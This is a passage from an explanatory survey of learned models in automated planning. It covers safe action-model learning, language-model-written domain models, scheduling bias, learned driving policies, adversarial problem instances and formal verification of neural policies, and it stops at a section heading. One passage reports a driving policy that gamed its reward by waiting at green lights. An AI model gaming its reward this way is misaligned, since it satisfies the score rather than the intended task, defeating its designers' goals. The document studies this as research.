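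The method is more interesting when the recordings leave a question open. Suppose the state also lists whether each package has been scanned, and every package in the recordings had been scanned before loading. There are three possibilities:

- Scanning is required before loading.
- Scanning has nothing to do with loading.
- The loading equipment scans the package itself, so being scanned is an effect of loading.

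The algorithm keeps "scanned" as a precondition, which is safe in all three cases. The third is the least obvious because the learned model is missing a real effect. But the model only allows loading packages that have already been scanned, so it correctly predicts that they are still scanned after loading.

### What the guarantee requires and what it costs

The proof of safety assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, that the recordings show every relevant fact correctly, and that preconditions and effects are simple lists of facts. The basic version also assumes that an action never uses the same object for two of its variables. Juba and colleagues give an extended algorithm that drops this assumption, and *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* covers actions whose effects depend on the state.

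The assumption about relevant facts is probably the hardest to meet. If the truck has a weight limit but the recordings don't include weights, the algorithm can't learn the limit. Its model will allow overweight loads, and the proof will not apply.

A planner that uses a safe model fails to solve some problems that have solutions. In the depot, the planner will not deliver an unscanned package even if scanning is irrelevant to delivery. Juba and colleagues prove that their model allows every plan that any other safe model consistent with the same recordings would allow, so solving more problems requires either collecting more data or accepting some risk.

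They also calculate how many recordings are enough. Suppose new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model leaves at most a fraction ε of them unsolved if the number of recordings m satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) × (2 ln 3 × K + ln(1/δ)).

K, the size of the model, is the number of ways to apply each kind of fact to each action's variables. For the depot without scanning, K is 10: four for loading, four for unloading, and two for driving, since the truck could be at either end of the drive. Setting both ε and δ to 5% gives 500 recordings. Adding the fact about scanning raises K to 12 and the number of recordings to 588, but adding packages changes neither.

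In practice, far fewer trajectories may be needed than the formula gives, because the formula has to cover every possible model of a given size, including very awkward ones. In experiments on 12 domains from planning competitions, the algorithm learned the real model from at most two trajectories per domain.

The number of recordings affects only the share of problems the planner solves. The safety guarantee holds even with one recording. Distribution shift is therefore much less dangerous than usual. If the depot starts to receive unusual deliveries, the planner may fail to find plans for them, but any plan it finds will still work as long as the assumptions hold.

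### Domain models written by language models

A language model can write a domain model from an English description, without any recordings. The result can be wrong in several ways. It may be invalid PDDL, which a parser detects immediately. It may be valid but make every task unsolvable, which a planner will usually reveal. Or it may be valid and let the planner find plans, but describe the domain incorrectly, like the depot model whose missing effect led to the impossible nine-action plan.

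Researchers can look for such errors by matching up the names in the generated model and a trusted reference model, then testing whether plans from each model work in the other. This is better than comparing the models' text, since two models can use different names or list harmless extra preconditions and still allow the same plans. The plans need to be tested in both directions. The correct 11-action plan works in the depot model with or without the missing effect, so testing only reference plans in the faulty model would miss the error. The nine-action plan from the faulty model exposes the error because it fails in the reference model. When a generated model is too strict, testing reference plans in it exposes the error.

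Exchanging a sample of plans can reveal a difference between the two models but can't prove that there is none. For a small task, a program can compare the models in every reachable state, checking that they allow the same actions with the same results. Both tests require a reference model, which benchmarks have but most real projects lack. A depot's engineers would have little reason to generate a model with a language model if they already had a reliable one.

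### Tycho and the limits of replay

When there is no reference model, developers can check a generated model against past observations. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In Tycho, a language model writes a Python program that predicts the next grid and whether the level has ended. The system can replay the recorded game through the program, compare its predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan.

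They compared four arrangements on the 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the system automatically called for repairs whenever the program failed to match the recordings. By the end of the run, the repaired programs reproduced 99.97% of the recorded transitions, but the versions available before each action had predicted only 88.1% of the transitions that followed. The 88.1% covers only actions taken when a program was working, which were about half of the total.

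In one game, the program had matched everything seen so far. It predicted that the player could safely enter a cell occupied by a moving patrol because the patrol would move out of the way. The move was safe, but because the contact destroyed the patrol. No earlier move had involved that kind of contact, so replaying earlier moves could not have revealed the mistake. The language model corrected the program, which then matched all 168 recorded transitions that the test graded, and the planner found a 12-action route that completed the level.

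In another game, the program reproduced the movements exactly but had the wrong goal. The player carried out long plans towards one guessed goal after another, and used 314 actions without completing a level. The accurate model of movement didn't help, because no recording showed what winning looked like.

Better replay also did not lead to the best play. Automatic repair produced far more accurate programs, but its efficiency score, which compares the number of actions with a human baseline, was 83.07, against 88.49 when the player decided when to ask for a model. However, there was only one run of each arrangement, and the difference could easily be due to the choice of games. Lehmann and colleagues also mention a separate study by Rodionov in which checking the program against past observations ranked first in all four settings. Replay is still useful for finding errors, because a program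 that fails it is certainly wrong somewhere.

With the newer language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, Tycho completed all 183 levels of the same games. But the games are forgiving, since a player who loses can restart the level and repair the program. Lehmann and colleagues treat a program's match with past observations as "evidence rather than proof".

Many action models can fit the same recorded executions, so safe action-model learning allows an action only when all of those models allow it. A language model typically produces just one of them, which may be more useful but lacks that safety guarantee.

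### When the data are biased

Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad schedule. Clinics often book two patients into the same slot because some won't come. Both arrive 36% of the time if each has a 40% chance of missing the appointment, but 81% of the time if each has a 10% chance. A scheduler that minimises total waiting will therefore double-book the patients with the highest predicted risk of not coming.

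Samorani and colleagues found that using forecasts of missed appointments to schedule clinic visits can make some racial groups wait longer. If a group misses more appointments on average, perhaps because its members have further to travel, the scheduler puts more of them in double-booked slots. A member of the group who always attends would still have a 60% chance of sharing a slot with another patient who turns up. This would happen even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated for the group.

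Removing race from the forecast's inputs may not help much, because other inputs, such as address or past attendance, can carry similar information. Samorani and colleagues instead propose changing the scheduler's objective to also minimise the difference in waiting times between groups. This corrects the scheduling decision directly, and the clinic can still use the forecast to reduce overall waiting.

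The planner can also bias the data that engineers use to improve the model. Paredes, Frank, Benton and Muise argue that planning is a source of sampling bias, because a system collects data about the actions it chooses. Suppose the depot's model correctly predicts 30 minutes for the main road but predicts 50 minutes for the river road, which takes 25. The planner always chooses the main road, so it never collects the data that would correct the error. If the model had predicted 20 minutes for the river road, the planner would have chosen it, and the first drive would have revealed the mistake. Errors that make an option look too good tend to be corrected this way after they cause trouble, but an error that makes an option look too bad can last indefinitely.

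The same thing can happen with safe action models. A planner that never loads unscanned packages will never record one being loaded, so the unnecessary precondition that packages be scanned stays in the model. Someone has to collect the missing evidence deliberately, by letting a human operator try the action or by running an experiment where failure would do little harm.

### Testing a model by the decisions it leads to

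Since the model is meant to help choose plans, a natural test is to measure its *decision loss*, the true cost of the plan chosen with the model minus the true cost of the best available plan.

Ranking models by the quality of the resulting plans can give a different order from ranking them by prediction error. Suppose a truck can take any of ten roads to a customer, and the fastest takes 30 minutes. One forecast is two minutes too long for every road, so the planner still picks the fastest. A second forecast is exact for nine roads but predicts 25 minutes for a road that takes 40. Its average error is smaller, at 1.5 minutes, but the planner picks the 40-minute road and the truck arrives ten minutes later than it could have.

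*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested this idea by keeping the total prediction error fixed and moving it between different parts of the state. Planning success was only weakly related to total error, but closely followed the error in the information the decisions depended on. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. At the longer of the two goal distances tested, planning with either of the two most accurate versions did worse than taking random actions. This result comes from one task, but it is a clear reason not to choose a model by one-step accuracy alone.

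Decision loss is harder to measure than prediction error, because engineers need to know what would have happened under plans the system didn't choose. In a simulator, they can run those plans. Tian and colleagues suggest executing the plan after every round of search on about 50 problems, and counting how many the planner solves after one round but fails after a later one. If there are many, a longer search will probably make the results worse. A simulator can be wrong too, so this measures the loss only in the simulated task.

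It is also worth checking whether forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A calibrated forecast of delays lets a scheduler decide how much spare time to leave. But a forecast that is calibrated on past plans may not be calibrated on the plans that a new planner chooses, which may be very different. Engineers should therefore compare predictions with outcomes for the chosen plans alone. In the example of the ten plans that each cost 100, the average error over all ten is zero, but the chosen plan costs about 15 more than predicted.

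A further precaution is to plan with several plausible models instead of one. If four models estimate the cost of each of the ten plans with independent errors, the average of their estimates has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, and the lowest estimated cost among the plans is about 92.3 instead of 84.6. The benefit shrinks if the models make the same mistakes, as four models trained on the same mislabelled positions probably would.

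For action models, a planner can cover all the plausible models without listing them. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) derives two models from the full set of models that fit the data. Plans from the strict model always work. The permissive model may produce plans that fail, but it always has a plan if the real problem has a solution. The depot can therefore use any plan from the strict model, and a delivery is impossible if even the permissive model has no plan for it. If only the permissive model has a plan for an unscanned package, the data don't show whether the delivery is possible, and someone at the depot will have to try loading one. Successful runs alone never prove that a precondition is necessary, so the permissive model is useful only when the data also include failed attempts.

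## What goes wrong when the decision rule is learned?

When a planner's model is wrong, engineers can still check the plan before anyone acts on it. But a learned policy's mistake takes effect immediately and changes the state in which the policy chooses its next action.

In most recent work the policy is a neural network. Its input describes the state, its output is a probability for each action, and the system takes the most probable action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that most methods for verifying neural networks deal with a single decision, such as how to label one image, and ignore the sequence of decisions that a policy makes.

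### Imitation, and trial and error

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, they record an expert (a person or a slower program) and train the network to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts in a simulator, a formula called the *reward* scores what happens, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely.

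A policy learned by imitation is trained only on states that the expert reached. If the depot's dispatcher always sends the truck out full, the truck always returns to either two waiting packages or none. If the learned policy ever sends it out with a single package, three remain, and the policy must choose its next action without a training example for that state.

In the worst case, a policy always chooses wrongly after its first mistake. If such a policy makes a mistake 1% of the time in familiar states, it makes about 37 wrong choices on average over 100 decisions. A policy with the same error rate that recovered immediately after each mistake would average one. Real policies fall between these two cases.

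In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a hand-written planner in CARLA, a driving simulator. The planner got a driving score of 73, and the network got 62. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, because the planner received information from the simulator about which hazard was coming.

Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because the policy trains on the states that its own actions lead to, but the result depends on the reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that an older driving reward sometimes produced cars that waited at green lights. The car received reward at every moment for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones, so the car could collect more reward by waiting through the green for the next red.

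They replaced it with a reward that has only one source of income:

r = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward for lesser offences such as speeding. A collision ends the run, and T is a further deduction for collisions and for running red lights. The car can complete the route only once, so waiting earns nothing. With the same amount of training, this reward led to a score of 38, compared with 34 for the older reward at its best setting. The score later rose to 64, and most of that gain came with 30 times as much training data.

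### Four kinds of failure

A depot policy can go wrong in the following ways:

- It breaks a hard constraint, for example by sending out a third package on a truck that holds two. A sound planner cannot do this in its own model, but a network can give a high probability to any action.
- It never reaches the goal. The truck might load a package, unload it again at the depot, and repeat.
- It reaches the goal at needless cost, for example by carrying the packages one at a time in 15 actions instead of 11.
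- It does well on average but very badly in rare cases.

Endless loops are a particular risk for policies. If actions always have the same result and the policy depends only on the current state, a truck that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same actions forever. A planner's search normally avoids this by detecting states it has already explored.

Averages can hide any of the other failures. Suppose one policy completes each of 1,000 deliveries in 12 actions, and another completes 998 of them in 11 actions each but never completes the other two. The second has the better average over completed deliveries. A long or failed run also doesn't prove that the policy is bad, since the task may have had no better solution.

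### Larger problems than in training

The hand-written depot rule works for any number of packages, but a learned rule may not, even if it is perfect on every training problem. For example, if all of those problems had four packages, the network might learn to send the truck back to the depot whenever fewer than four packages are at the customer's. On four-package problems, this matches the correct rule, which is to go back whenever a package is still waiting. With six packages, the truck would stop after two runs and leave two packages behind.

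Larger problems also take more decisions, so small error rates compound, as they do in a learned model's predictions. A problem with forty packages takes 119 actions, and a policy that chooses correctly 99% of the time has only a 30% chance of making no mistakes.

Planning researchers are trying to train *general policies*, which should solve every problem in a domain, whatever the problem's size. In a keynote abstract for PRL (2026), a workshop on planning and reinforcement learning, Gerevini and Serina describe such networks, which generate action sequences for new problems. They list generalisation and robustness among the challenges and regard symbolic models and plan validators as essential for keeping the plans correct.

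*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer et al., 2021) measured how problem size affects accuracy on a related task. NeuroSAT is a neural network that decides whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. Many planning tasks can be written as satisfiability problems. After training on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right on 89.1% of new formulas of the same size, 81.1% of those with 50 to 100 variables and 64.4% of those with 100 to 300. Since half of the generated formulas are satisfiable, guessing would score about 50%.

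A learned heuristic can also get worse on larger problems, but the search around it still checks every action.

### Small changes that mislead a solver

Geisler and colleagues also looked for *adversarial instances*, which are problems altered slightly to make a solver fail. They used changes that let them derive the correct answer from the original problem's answer, so they didn't have to solve the altered problem from scratch.

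The formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true when A and C are true and B is false. Deleting B from the first bracket keeps the formula true for those values. Any such edit is allowed if every bracket keeps at least one part that the known solution makes true, because the formula then stays satisfiable.

A delivery route works similarly. Suppose the shortest round trip is known and a new stop Z is added. Putting Z between stops A and B costs a detour of

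d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) − d(A,B),

where d is the distance. If the smallest detour over all pairs of stops is between two neighbours on the old route, the best new route simply inserts Z there. To see why, take any route through all the stops and remove Z. What remains can't be shorter than the old best route, and the detour it saved can't be smaller than the smallest one.

Changing up to 5% of the parts of satisfiable formulas reduced NeuroSAT's accuracy on them to below 20%, and changing just 0.2% reduced it to below 50%. Random changes did little harm. A network that plans routes was much less fragile. Adding five well-placed stops made its routes a little over 2% longer than the best ones, about the same gap as a simple hand-written rule leaves on unaltered problems.

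These figures don't measure how often a solver would fail in practice, because nobody is choosing a depot's orders to defeat its software. The networks are also old. But the results show that a solver can be highly accurate on a test set and still fail on problems that look almost identical to those in it.

### Learned schedulers against constraint solvers

In a *job shop*, each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and each machine can handle only one operation at a time. The usual aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. A learned policy builds the schedule by repeatedly choosing which operation to start next. If the program restricts the policy to permitted operations, the schedule will be valid, and the likely failure is that it takes longer than necessary.

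How good a learned scheduler looks therefore depends on what it is compared with. *SLAB* (2026) compares a learned policy for factories that make prefabricated building modules with several simple rules. On 100 orders of ten modules each, schedules averaged 231.2 hours under first-in-first-out and 216.0 hours when the shortest operation was started first. A conventional search that ran for 300 seconds on one processor core found schedules averaging 209.5 hours, and it beat the shortest-first rule on 98 of the 100 orders. A policy that improved on the shortest-first rule by 2% would still produce longer schedules than the search on average, although it might be worth having in a factory that must reschedule within seconds.

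*Constraint solvers*, which search for values that satisfy a list of stated constraints, are a stronger baseline for learned rules. They can sometimes prove that no better schedule exists. *FrontierCO* (2025) reports that the commercial solver CPLEX came, on average, within 0.01% of the reference solutions even on hard *flexible* job shops, where an operation can use any of several machines. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Yuraszeck and colleagues tested four constraint solvers on 332 job-shop problems, the largest with 1,000 jobs and 1,000 machines. Two of the solvers proved the most schedules optimal, but a third found the best schedules for problems of industrial size.

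*FrontierCO* also reports that three neural methods did worse on harder problems in a different task, choosing sites for facilities with limited capacity. Their average gaps were 43% to 81% on the easy problems and exactly 100% on the hard ones, which probably means they returned no usable solution. A hand-designed method stayed within about 0.5% on both.

A scheduler can also combine a neural network with a solver. *Would you let HAL-320 be your captain today?* (Teichteil-Koenigsbuch, 2022) describes an experiment of this kind from Airbus. The problems were projects whose tasks have fixed durations, must follow certain other tasks and share limited resources. A *graph neural network*, which processes items and the links between them, learned from schedules that a constraint solver had produced. Of the 2,040 problems, 80% were for training and 20% for testing.

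The network's schedules could break constraints, so the solver took each one as a starting point and made it feasible. To test whether this helped, the Airbus team measured how long the solver alone needed to find a schedule of the same quality. Starting from the network's schedule was faster on some benchmarks and slower on others.

As with the learned starting guesses on the Space Station, a bad guess slows the solver, but the solver still enforces the constraints. A factory with spare computing power could run the solver both with and without the guess and use whichever schedule is ready first.

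### Predicting a driver and driving

The simulator nuPlan, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, tests driving software in two ways. Driving researchers call all such programs planners, including networks that output a path without searching. In an *open-loop* test, the recording plays back unchanged, and the planner's predictions never move the car. The score measures how closely the predicted path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds. The score covers progress, comfort, speed and time to collision, and usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The surrounding vehicles either follow their recorded paths ("non-reactive") or respond to the car ("reactive").

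Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran learned planners against the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a rule that is over twenty years old. IDM follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²),

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. Engineers choose a, the maximum acceleration, and the exponent δ. On an empty road the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. If the gap shrinks to s\*, the bracket can't be positive, so the car stops accelerating or brakes.

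IDM scored 38 out of 100 in open loop, but 77 in closed loop with reactive traffic. PDM-Open, a simple network, scored 86 in open loop and 54 in closed loop. The best learned planner in closed loop scored 72. In one scene, IDM drove safely but chose a different lane from the human driver, which ruined its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was in control, small errors built up and the car left the road.

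Some changes moved the two scores in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues added the car's last two seconds of motion to the inputs of a network that had no lane information, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. A likely reason is that continuing the recent motion predicts a human driver well, but in closed loop the recent motion includes the network's own errors.

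The same team then built PDM-Closed, which creates 15 variants of the IDM path, simulates each and picks the best. It scored 92 in reactive traffic, which is impressive for hand-written rules, but the test conditions helped it. PDM-Closed rates paths with a formula very like the benchmark's own, and it received a perfect map and the exact positions of other vehicles. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, adds that the reactive traffic also follows IDM, which may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) simulated the traffic differently, the scores of rule-based planners fell.

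Learned planners have since caught up on the original test. The scores below come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), except for CaRL's, which Jaeger and colleagues report. The last column shows scores on interPlan, a version of nuPlan with unusual situations and more interaction between vehicles.

| Planner | Decision rule | Non-reactive | Reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
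| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned from recordings | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | learned from recordings | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | reinforcement learning | – | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive\* | learned, with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | chooses between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

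GIGAFLOW, trained entirely in simulated traffic, beats PDM-Closed without any rules added afterwards. The two planners that learned only from recordings lose six to eight points when the traffic reacts, while CaRL loses less than one. Planners that combine learning and rules score highest.

Rare bad cases don't show up in these averages. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each caused 25 collisions in 1,118 scenes, or about one in 45, and scored zero in 35 and 32 scenes respectively. The true danger is probably lower. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 collisions that Mosaic still caused, and found that ten resulted from faults in the benchmark and that no planner could have avoided them. But PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* both scored zero on all ten interPlan scenes with crashed cars in the road.

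All of these planners received other vehicles' positions from the simulator. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested 16 textbook planners using positions from a neural network that processes camera images. Look left the perception of UniAD, a driving model that goes from images to a path, unchanged and replaced its learned planner with each textbook planner in turn. In a photorealistic simulator, nine scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes.

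All 16 textbook planners had fewer collisions for the amount they drove, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The other 14 failed in a different way, because they drove more slowly and didn't get as far.

### Which failures are new?

Hand-written rules break constraints too, as the equal collision counts for PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* show, but the cause is easier to trace. PDM-Closed assumes that every other vehicle keeps its present speed and direction, so an engineer who sees it hit a turning car knows which assumption to examine. CaRL has about two million parameters, none of which is a rule about turning cars that the engineer could examine.

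Swapping parts can help locate a fault. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception network, and Look concludes that the learned planner was at fault. That conclusion is reasonable, though slightly too strong, because planners that steer differently soon receive different camera images. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the swap doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault.

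Failing to reach the goal is similar. PDM-Closed can't change lanes because nobody wrote a rule for it. That probably explains some of its trouble on interPlan. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that even perfect knowledge of other vehicles' movements raised its score there only from 42.5 to 47.0. CaRL sometimes misses motorway exits. Its developers know this, but there is no missing rule for them to add.

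Learned decision rules can fail in new ways, such as waiting at green lights to collect a reward or drifting away from the states in an expert's recordings. Hand-written rules have no training data to depart from, but they can also fail outside the situations their designers had in mind. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, loses more than half of its score on interPlan, which contradicts the claim in *Towards learning-based planning* that rule-based planners have no trouble with distribution shift.

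Learned rules do better in some respects. CaRL took 14 milliseconds per decision on nuPlan, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed, and in CARLA it drove 31% faster on average than the higher-scoring hand-written planner. On interPlan, FlowDrive\* scored 78 to PDM-Closed's 54 in scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, but PDM-Closed led 62 to 39 in dense traffic. Neither lead is certain, because there were only ten scenes of each type. Look's best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's learned planner when another car steered straight at it, because both relied on forecasts that missed the turn, and the learned planner, which drove faster, had sometimes already passed the other car.

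The effects of a repair are harder to predict when the rule is learned. An engineer can add a lane-change rule to PDM-Closed and work out when it will apply, but retraining a network can alter its choice in any state. Geisler and colleagues retrained NeuroSAT with altered formulas among its examples. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 54% under attack and from 64.4% to 67.0% on the largest formulas. On one outside collection of problems, it fell from 66.1% to 63.7%, though that change is small enough to be chance.

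## Can a learned policy be proved safe?

Researchers have proved some small learned policies safe in precisely described environments. Such a proof covers every state in a specified set, whereas a test run covers one path from one starting state.

These proofs are of two kinds. Step-wise verification checks whether the network can choose a bad action for some input in a given region, which concerns a single decision. Multi-step verification checks whether the policy and its environment, running together, can ever reach a bad state, which concerns every decision in every possible run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses these terms. The tools for step-wise verification are more mature.

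### A safe policy that fails a one-step check

Suppose the depot's truck has room for a third package, but the rules forbid carrying more than two. Let x be the number of packages aboard and y the number waiting. The policy loads a package when

ReLU(y − x) > 1,

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When the policy doesn't load, the truck takes whatever is aboard to the customer and comes back empty.

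A one-step check might test whether the policy ever loads a package when two are aboard and up to four are waiting. The check fails because the score is 2 at x = 2 and y = 4, so the policy loads a third package.

But suppose the truck always starts empty with four packages waiting:

| Aboard (x) | Waiting (y) | ReLU(y − x) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | load |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | load |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | drive |

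Later trips start with fewer packages, and the truck never carries three. The state that failed the check contains six packages, but the depot never had more than four, so the closed loop cannot reach that state and is therefore safe.

Engineers could make the one-step check pass by leaving out all states with more than four packages, but to justify that, they would have to show that the truck never reaches those states, which is a multi-step question. Even a policy that is robust at every step can become unsafe as small errors build up over a long run, as Marzari and colleagues point out.

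### Turning a network into constraints

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU to the total. The sums are linear, so only the ReLU needs special treatment. If z goes in and r comes out, there are two cases:

- z ≤ 0 and r = 0;
- z ≥ 0 and r = z.

Within each case everything is linear, and computers solve systems of linear equations and inequalities quickly. To check the depot policy, an engineer gives a solver the region (x = 2 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 4), the network (z = y − x, with the two cases for r) and the bad outcome (r > 1). The bad outcome is impossible when r = 0. In the other case, y − 2 must exceed 1, so y must be 4, and the solver returns that state as a counterexample. If the bad outcome had been impossible in both cases, the property would have held for the whole region.

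Each unit has two cases, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The maximum is about 4.3 billion for a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for one with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

Solvers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. With x = 2 and y between 0 and 4, z lies between −2 and 2, so r lies between 0 and 2. These bounds don't show whether r can exceed 1, so the solver splits the region. It finds that r is at most 1 for y up to 3, so the policy never loads there, but r is 2 for y = 4, so the policy does load. Bounds can also show that a unit's total is negative throughout a region, in which case the solver needs to check only one of the unit's two cases.

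Bounds are often too loose because the calculation treats units as independent even when they share inputs. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 4, and a network computes ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − y). Each term can reach 4, so simple bounds give a maximum of 8. The true maximum is 4, because the two terms are never both positive. If the solver splits the region according to whether y is at least x, one term is zero on each side and the bound falls to 4. In a deep network, the looseness in each layer's bounds carries into the next, so a solver may need a great many splits.

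*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used solver that combines the two techniques by splitting cases and recalculating the bounds after every split. This works well on many networks, but it can still take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

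ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Julian and colleagues proposed compressing a collision-avoidance policy into a neural network in 2016, and the ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. A typical one-step property might be that the network never advises holding course when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

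In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, many tools performed similarly on an ACAS Xu property. On other learned policies, tools based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. Finding every input that leads to a bad choice takes much longer than finding one. On VCAS, a related collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds, while PREMAP, an approximate method, identified 90.8% of the bad region in 12.8 seconds, with no error in the part it identified.

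None of this establishes whether the aircraft will collide. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object that a person chooses the one-step properties without considering how each action changes the next input. Their own method covers the closed loop:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells.
2. For each cell c, use a verification tool to find A(c), the set of all actions that the network might choose somewhere in the cell.
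3. Give every cell that overlaps the unsafe region a failure probability of 1.
4. For every other cell, calculate

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ T(c′ | c, a) × P(c′).

Here T(c′ | c, a) is the probability that action a leads from cell c to cell c′. If an action's result could land in several cells, the method assumes the worst one. It also assumes the worst action in A(c), even if the network chooses that action only in a small part of the cell. The calculated probability can therefore be too high but never too low, provided the model of the aircraft's motion is correct.

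Large cells make the result too pessimistic to be useful, but small cells take too long. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell only if the network might choose more than one action in it. They first run the network at the cell's corners, and if two corners give different actions, the program can split the cell without calling the slow verification tool. The method produced useful guarantees for collision-avoidance networks that were only loosely inspired by ACAS X.

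### Grouping states by predicates

Planning tasks often involve counts of packages, blocks or tiles, and the number of states quickly becomes too large to list. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) presents *policy predicate abstraction*, which groups states that give the same answers to a set of *predicates*, or true-or-false tests such as x ≥ 3. The method draws an arrow from one group to another if, in at least one state of the first group, the policy chooses an action that leads to a state in the second. A solver checks whether each arrow exists, and each check involves only one decision by the network.

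The definition of an arrow guarantees that every real run follows some path of arrows, so if no path leads from the starting group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. This means the simplified model keeps every bug. The NASA group that checked part of the Remote Agent also worked on a simplified model, but had not proved that its simplification kept every bug.

The reverse does not hold, because a path of arrows may not match any real run. The depot example shows how the method deals with such false alarms:

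1. Begin with the single predicate x ≥ 3, which gives two groups, "at most two aboard" and "three or more aboard". The solver finds the state x = 2, y = 4, where the policy loads, so it draws an arrow from the safe group to the unsafe one.
2. Test this path from the real start, x = 0 and y = 4. One loading action leaves one package aboard, not three. The path is a false alarm. Add the predicates x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 2, so that the groups record how many packages are aboard.
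3. Search again. There is now a path with three loading actions. In the real run, the first two lead to x = 2 and y = 2, where the policy drives away. This is another false alarm.
4. Add the predicate x + y ≤ 4. If that holds and two packages are aboard, at most two are waiting, so the score is 0 and the policy doesn't load. Loading leaves the total unchanged and delivery lowers it, so the total never rises above four. No path leads to an unsafe group, and the policy is safe.

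The two false alarms have different causes. The environment rules out the path in step 2, because no policy could put three packages on an empty truck with one action. The policy rules out the path in step 3. The truck had room and packages were waiting, so a different policy could have loaded a third package.

A program can detect and remove the first kind without considering the network. It works backwards from the unsafe state. To have three packages after loading, the truck must have had two before. The second kind takes more work, because the new predicate has to reflect where the network's choice changes. The program compares the state that justified the arrow (x = 2, y = 4) with the one the run actually reaches (x = 2, y = 2) and adds a predicate that separates them. Both x + y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 2 do this, but y ≤ 2 leaves other false alarms, so the program would need more rounds if it picked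 that one.

In the 2022 experiments, people supplied the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. In their tests, only their approach proved any policy safe.

The 2022 experiments also show why simpler approaches struggle. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Listing every state that the policy could reach used up the 4 GB of memory on every task except a small racetrack. Another approach, bounded model checking, encodes a whole run as a single solver query, with one copy of the network for each step. On a task where a truck must not cross a bridge overloaded, it took 57 seconds to find a one-step unsafe run for the network with 16 units per layer and 5.7 hours for the network with 32. On a task with six blocks to stack, it found no unsafe run and got through at most six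 steps in 12 hours. Bounded model checking is better suited to *falsification*, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses to mean looking for a failure without proving that none exists.

Policy predicate abstraction proved the block-stacking policies safe from every starting state. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. On the racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates were fine enough to distinguish every state. Vinzent and colleagues also found that checking a system with its policy could be faster than checking the system without one, because a fixed policy visits far fewer states, which can outweigh the time spent analysing the network.

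### When actions have random results

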